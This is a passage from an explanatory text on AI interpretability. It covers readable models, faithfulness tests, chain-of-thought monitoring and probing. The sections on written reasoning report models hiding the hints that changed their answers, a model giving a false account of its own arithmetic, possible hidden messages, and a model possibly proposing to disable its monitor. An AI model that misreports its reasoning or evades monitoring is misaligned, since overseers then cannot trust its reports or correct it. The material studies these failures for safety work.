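E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a patient dies, and x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, such as age and temperature. Each f is a curve that the training algorithm fits to one input, and β₀ is a baseline. The function g divides the chance of dying by the chance of surviving and takes the logarithm, which gives the log odds. This rules out impossible predictions like the flu rate of −2.6 per cent. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

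Caruana and colleagues built such a model for patients with pneumonia. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. If only age and temperature made any difference, the model would score two patients roughly like this:

| | Aged 86, fever above 41.5 °C | Aged 40, normal temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature | +1.00 | 0.00 |
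| Total | −0.85 | −2.47 |
| Probability of death | 30% | 8% |

A reader can see how much each input contributes, and can look up any other age on the same graph.

The effect of some inputs depends on the value of others. In these data, cancer raises the risk most for the youngest adults, whereas among patients without cancer the risk rises with age. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for a few pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps. The model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

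This model was about as accurate as the opaque methods it was compared with. Its AUROC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.783, and the best opaque method's was 0.784.

Wider comparisons have found broadly similar results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published tests on real tabular data. They judged the loss of performance from using additive models to be modest for many uses, and found these models particularly competitive on smaller datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 datasets on which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five opaque methods. All of this evidence comes from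 tabular data, where each column already has a meaning.

An additive model can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the pairwise terms in such models are often so jagged that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple bell-like shape, and on six datasets it approached the accuracy of models with jagged terms. A model can also have too many terms to read. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six that add most to a particular patient's risk. In Lipton's terms, the model is largely decomposable, but nobody could simulate all of it.

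### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model grew out of a mid-1990s project that aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

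Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Suppose that 5 in 100 of them die with intensive care and 25 in 100 would die without it. A model trained on the records would predict a 5 per cent risk of death. That forecast is accurate for patients who get intensive care, but if a hospital uses it to decide who can go home, it will be far too low for those sent home.

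The researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home too. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see and change its weight for asthma, so they preferred that model despite its lower accuracy.

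Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They trained their additive model on 9,847 of them and kept the rest for testing. They found the asthma pattern again and noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The original researchers had missed both of these patterns.

This is good evidence for readable models, because people found one dangerous rule and two suspicious ones by inspecting the model. But the weights alone don't show that the asthma rule is dangerous. Its weight is a negative number that is accurate for patients treated as these were. To object to it, a reader has to know how hospitals treat asthma patients and how this hospital plans to use the score. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that lung disease and chest pain are similar cases, and they call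 for further investigation. A misleading pattern that agreed with medical opinion might have aroused no suspicion.

Repairing the model also takes outside knowledge. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. An expert can redraw the graph to show a higher risk, but can't estimate the right number from records of patients who mostly went to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn that deleting the asthma input and retraining may change the other graphs. The retrained model could also use wheezing, another of the 46 inputs, as a partial substitute for asthma.

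### What people do with a clear model

The researchers who caught the asthma rule were studying the model, but most users just want help with the case in front of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments on such users, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants could see its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same flats and, almost always, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

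In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats and then saw twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last flat was a trap, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

People who saw the clear two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow it more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input model, although most would have done better simply to copy either. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The later experiments varied the conditions:

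| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the price of three-bathroom flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | About half the people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Worse with visible weights, unless people saw the warning |

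Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to take in. The fourth experiment supports this, since a one-line warning removed the difference. In the first two experiments, people did worst with the clear eight-input model, both at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through models that researchers usually consider readable, and similarly found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

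The flat experiments used laypeople, one kind of model and one task, so doctors using a risk score might behave differently. The researchers also saw from the model's large weight on bathrooms which flats it would overprice, and they used such flats to test participants. Visible weights therefore helped the researchers find faults, even though they hindered the participants who were estimating prices.

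### Language models with most of their weights set to zero

Additive models do not suit chatbots, because a word's contribution depends on the words around it. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make language models readable by removing most of their internal connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

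A neuron with only a few connections can take part in fewer unrelated calculations. To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They compared the sparse model with a dense model, which had ordinary non-zero weights and predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Its circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

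Another circuit, which closes nested lists, averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads), but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers predicted from this that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For models of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never match the leading models. They worked through only three tasks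 by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" suggests using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early trial, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark had opened a string, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The researchers propose doing the same for narrow but important subjects such as deception.

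Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a describable function. They set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model describe the passages where this changed the predictions, and checked the description on new text. The descriptions held up for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. The sparse models did clearly better, but about 85 per cent or more of their non-zero weights still lack a reliable short description.

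In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the activations instead of the weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, at most 8 of which can be active at a time. A language model described the neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each one. Its predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the neurons of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

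A small, readable circuit may still misrepresent the model. The 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" if the sentence had a male name and "when" if it had a female one. That circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that two models could appear to share most of a circuit or much less of it, depending on the rule for breaking ties between equally scored components.

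### Which of the five steps readability secures

When a model is as short as the CORELS list, a readable design establishes most steps of the argument from inspection to safety. Anyone who has the list can inspect it (step 1), although an owner can still keep a simple model secret. The description is the model itself, so it is true (step 2) and leaves out none of the model's rules (step 3). Anyone with the list can also work out what it will predict for a person unlike anyone in the data (step 4).

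These guarantees are weaker for larger models. Each graph in the readmission model is accurate, and a computer can add up the terms for any patient, but someone who reads six of more than 4,000 terms may miss the one that matters. Researchers can read every weight in a weight-sparse language model, but they rely on circuits to make sense of the weights. A circuit is a description that may be false, and researchers have so far worked out only a few, for simple tasks.

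Readability does not establish the fifth step, even for the shortest model. Hospital staff could know exactly what score the model would give every asthma patient and still send those patients home if they didn't know why earlier patients had survived.

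## Checking that an explanation describes what the model did

When a model is too large for people to read directly, as they can the CORELS list, they have to rely on a description of what it did. The second of the five steps from inspection to safety is checking that the description is true, which is easy to skip when the description is convincing.

### True explanations and convincing ones

Transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of a model. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, namely how accurately the explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is an effect on readers, who may find an explanation convincing whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often mix up faithfulness and plausibility, or don't state which of them they are testing.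 (Researchers who study circuits also use "faithfulness" more narrowly, for how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output.)

Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone from certain postcodes, but the bank tells one of these applicants that her income was too low. If her income is modest, she will probably believe this explanation. It is plausible but unfaithful, because the model rejected her for her postcode. Telling her that the last digit of her postcode counted against her would be faithful if it did, but she may think the letter contains an error. Transparency is separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, since a bank could use a three-rule model that anyone could follow and still send applicants the wrong reasons.

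Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, along with reasons for it, and believes that those reasons produced the prediction.

Trials with users don't show whether an explanation is faithful, even when it helps the users do better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. If the system is right 80 times in 100, users who distrust answers with highlighted punctuation will catch all 20 errors. The highlighting is useful, but it gives a false account of how the system reached each answer. They would also exclude human ratings of explanations from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell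 by looking whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation.

Like Rudin, they expect any explanation of a complex model to be wrong on some inputs, so a critic who looks for such an input will find one. They consider such refutations unproductive and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. They offer no scale for measuring faithfulness, and how much is enough presumably depends on what people will do with the explanation.

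### Deleting what the explanation names

Many explanations are heat maps, which score each word or pixel by importance. Anyone who can run the model can test a heat map by deleting the highest-scoring words and running the model again. If the map is right, the output should change a lot, while deleting the lowest-scoring words should change it little. Researchers also delete everything except the highest-scoring words to see whether those are enough to produce the same output.

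Suppose a model rates film reviews, and a heat map gives "superb" the top score for this one:

| Text | Probability that the review is positive |
|---|---|
| The plot is thin but the acting is superb | 0.90 |
| The same without "superb" | 0.50 |
| "Superb" alone | 0.86 |
| The same without "plot" | 0.91 |

Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.40, and keeping nothing else lowers it by only 0.04. Both results support the map.

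The test is less reliable when words overlap or interact. In "superb, brilliant acting", the model may use both adjectives, but deleting either one might leave the probability at 0.89, because the other is enough. In "not bad", the effect of each word depends on the other, which a list of separate scores cannot show. Heat maps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg point out but do not necessarily endorse.

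Deleting words also makes a sentence unlike most of the model's training data, so the output may change merely because the input is odd. Deleting the same number of random words gives a baseline for this effect. Even a change larger than the baseline shows only that a word mattered, not why. The model might treat "superb" as praise, or it might have learned that people who write "superb" tend to give high marks.

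### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which are heat maps for images, depend on what the model has learned. They made a map for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input, and made new maps along the way. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the trained network's, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

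In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | After the weights or labels became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much a small change in the pixel would change the output | Map changed substantially |
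| GradCAM | By the effect of the last convolutional layer, which marks broad regions | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but discarding negative values on the way back through the network | No change with random weights; with random labels, still highlighted most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | By multiplying a gradient by the pixel's value, or its difference from a baseline | Positive and negative scores were scrambled, but the picture looked much the same |

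The methods in the bottom row show how easily a saliency map can mislead a viewer. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0. Multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, so the map takes the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. With photographs, the researchers could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of the network. They also ran an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a model or training data, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

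A method that fails such a test is useless for finding faults in what that network learned. Passing doesn't show that the method is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

The failures are open to dispute too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, a map of the trained network may rightly outline it, and a map of a random network may outline it too because there is little else to outline. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed between trained and random networks. So Adebayo and colleagues had not shown that the method never reflects what a network has learned, but someone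 who uses it on ordinary photographs still can't tell by looking at the map whether it does. Researchers also know which object a map should highlight in images they made themselves, whereas most real images have no correct map to compare with.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerned attention, a mechanism in transformers and some earlier language models. Attention gives each word a share of influence on the next stage of the calculation, and the shares add up to 1. Barez and colleagues recount that the arrival of transformers led researchers to display these shares as a way of seeing how the model works. The shares are part of the model's calculation, unlike a saliency map, and some researchers regarded models with attention as inherently interpretable.

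In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. On Jacovi and Goldberg's account, they took individual inputs and looked for different explanations of similar decisions. If moving an attention weight of 0.7 from "superb" to "the" barely changes the probability a model gives a review, the weight is poor evidence that "superb" determined the prediction.

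Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter criticised this approach in a reply the same year. They instead trained whole models to imitate the original model's predictions while producing different attention maps. They also showed that some attention maps do carry useful information about a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, while Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

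Neither assumption is safe. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, as Rudin argued about COMPAS and its imitation, so two different explanations may both be faithful, each to its own model. An alternative attention map removes the reason to trust the original without testing it, though it does not prove the original false. A developer who offers attention as an explanation therefore needs to test it by deletion or some other intervention, as with any heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more broadly that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to check before anyone relies on it.

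### What models write about their own reasoning

Many current language models write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before the answer. This passage may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

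Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model has already settled on an answer and composes reasons for it. Testers add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that computation. Testers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer gets worse as expected.
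- The model hides information in its choice of words. Testers paraphrase the reasoning and check whether performance falls.

No leading developer publishes results for the full set.

In a 2025 cue experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

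Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. One kind only reordered the options. The other five were written into the prompt, and they changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Young then used two methods to measure whether the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged the cases where it found none.

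| Hint, if the wrong answer is B | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists B as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
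| Unauthorised access to the answer key shows B | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, the models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size made little difference.

The gap for the professor hint comes mostly from different definitions of acknowledgement. A model might write that a professor favours B, say it will check for itself, and then argue for B on other grounds. The word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the argument depended on the professor may not.

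DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent of hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 59 per cent in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges applied different criteria, and the model may have changed, so a disclosure rate is hard to interpret without the details of the test. Comparisons within one test are more informative. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's corresponding non-reasoning model described the cue's influence only 7 per cent of the time, compared with R1's 59 per cent.

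A model's reasoning may leave out a hint because the hint did not affect the answer. Suppose a model is unsure about 9 questions in 100 and switches at random to one of the three other options when asked again. About 3 of those switches will land on the hinted answer by chance, and the reasoning will correctly leave out the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and all its hints suggest wrong answers.

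*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection. A model's computation is spread over many parallel processes, so any account of it in ordinary language has to leave things out, and an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The objection has some merit, but the hints in these experiments changed the answer, so explanations that omitted them left out a reason that mattered. Similarly, a bank that rejected an applicant because of her postcode but mentioned only her income would mislead her, even though no letter can list every factor. The paper is more persuasive when it warns that training models to mention hints may teach them to do only that, without improving their accounts of their other reasons.

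Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning passages but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Models can also reason unfaithfully without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving plausible arguments for contradictory answers to ordinary questions, such as arguing both that X is bigger than Y and that Y is bigger than X. For the newest closed models, outsiders depend largely on the developers' own figures. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, show unfaithful reasoning in every model but less of it in the more powerful ones. By contrast, OpenAI's report on GPT-6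 Astra shows lower faithfulness than an earlier model in some scenarios.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests will become less useful as models improve, because testers have nothing to study when a model ignores the hint. Hints still changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers from each of the models Young tested, but those are not the strongest models available.

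Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do on similar inputs. A model might judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees this answer and the description of a similar patient, and predicts what the first model will decide. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

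(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time without explanations and 81 per cent with them, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.25, or 24 per cent. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors, and tests with chains of thought led to the same conclusion. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

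But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which is the opposite of what the stated principle predicts. Sex, race and age were not generally the features behind misleading explanations, which suggests that models were not mainly concealing biases. When models predicted people's income, changing the education level made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The researchers think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most.

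### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does mental arithmetic. When they asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 = 95, it described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

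The researchers traced features inside the model while it did such sums, and found parallel routes instead. One route estimated the rough size of the total, and another worked out its last digit. If the estimate puts the total between 90 and 100 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way to do the sums.

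The school method predicts the model's answer exactly whenever the model adds correctly, so Haiku's explanation would score perfectly on those sums in a test based on predicting answers. The explanation would mislead people when the model makes mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the one gets 85, whereas a model whose rough estimate is off might get 105. An engineer who believed the model's account would look for a carrying step that may not exist.

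The case does not show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable, because Haiku gave its account afterwards, in reply to a question. The description of the model as using parallel routes also needs checking. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news summary of the research, notes that Anthropic's methods capture only part of the computation, so they could in principle have missed a carrying step.

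### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Written reasoning can be useful for safety without being a complete and accurate account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but argues that most safety analysis doesn't need the reasoning to be faithful all the time. The text only needs to contain enough information for developers to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that it might.

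METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which helps a model with tasks that require planning or holding many steps in memory. In the hint experiments, the model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, because copying takes no working out. Moving stolen data out of a company's network might take dozens of steps, and a model that needs the scratchpad to keep track of them will probably leave traces of the plan there. After a hacking incident in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own safeguard, but the incident was a real case, unlike the quiz questions in the hint experiments.

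Davies and Bearman suggest directly measuring the benefit of reading a model's reasoning by comparing monitors that see only its actions with monitors that also see its reasoning. If monitors catch 60 of 100 planted acts of sabotage from actions alone and 80 when they also read the reasoning, then the reasoning helps them catch 20 more, regardless of how many hints the model fails to mention in a quiz.

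The result holds only for models that still need to write their plans down and don't disguise them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. If a model proposes in its reasoning to disable its monitor, that is a good reason to stop it and investigate, even if much of the surrounding text is unfaithful. But innocent reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model may act on something it never writes down.

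## Checking that information found by a probe is used

Researchers who don't want to rely on what a model writes can search its activations instead. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present, but people easily make the further claim that the model uses it.

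### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want a probe for truth. They run a few hundred true and false statements through a model, leave the model's own weights alone and record the activations at one layer. Then they fit a formula that predicts the labels from those activations. For a linear probe, the usual formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The formula then adds b and converts the total into a probability, p. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights also define a direction in the activations, which is why researchers speak of a model's "truth direction".

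Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy or AUROC on statements they left out of its training data. Accuracy has to be higher than the probe would get by always giving the most common label.

### A perfect probe for a number that does nothing

Consider a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = x1
h2 = x2
output = 1·h1 + 0·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
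| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A probe with weights (0, 10) and b = −5 gives a probability of 0.993 when x2 is 1 and 0.007 when it is 0, so it identifies x2 correctly every time. But x2 never affects the output, because the network multiplies h2 by zero.

Suppose this network decides on loans, x1 records whether the applicant repaid earlier loans, and x2 records whether the applicant is a woman. An auditor who found x2 with a probe and concluded that the network bases its decisions on sex would be wrong. The same mistake can make a model look safer than it is. A developer might show that a model's activations distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones and conclude that the model will refuse the dangerous ones, although its refusals may depend on something else. A study of hospital triage found that probes were accurate even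 though outputs were poor.

The zero is easy to see in a network this small. But the activations at one layer of a large model pass through millions or billions more weights before they reach the output, so researchers need tests to check whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

### Ruling out that the probe learned the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, and a powerful one may learn to work out the property for itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using 45 tags. They also made a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. The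 probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally good at real grammar, but the second can also learn nonsense almost perfectly, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes words easier to tell apart.

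*Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies a weakness in the random-tag check. Activations encode which word is present, and the word determines its random tag, which contradicts Hewitt and Liang's assumption that activations cannot encode random tags. A prompt-based probing method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

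A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activations copied from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with average gains in AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had detected more than position.

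High selectivity makes it more likely that the information was in the activations, but the perfect probe for x2 would also pass this test.

### Training a model that has no use for the information

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one group of networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a comparison group on the same number of ordinary pairs.

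The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences in which tense varied. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.93 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 82.79 per cent after training in which tense was useless. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started with. These are lists of numbers that represent words, learned in earlier training on other text. When the researchers used random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82 to 61 per cent in one type of network. Even then, whether tense was useful in training made little difference to the probe's accuracy.

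In an artificial version, networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still identify which strings contained it far more often than chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information. The results show that a probe's accuracy can't be used to distinguish a network that needs tense from one that doesn't, though they don't show that the ordinary networks ignored tense.

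### Removing the information

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a single probe direction w, researchers can do this with the formula

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Doing this to h2 in the two-neuron network defeats the perfect probe and leaves every output as it was.

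In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A property can leave traces along many directions, so they trained a probe, removed its directions from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until probes did no better than always choosing the most common label. Removing any directions might harm the model, so they also removed an equal number of random directions as a control.

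BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, so it started out right about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
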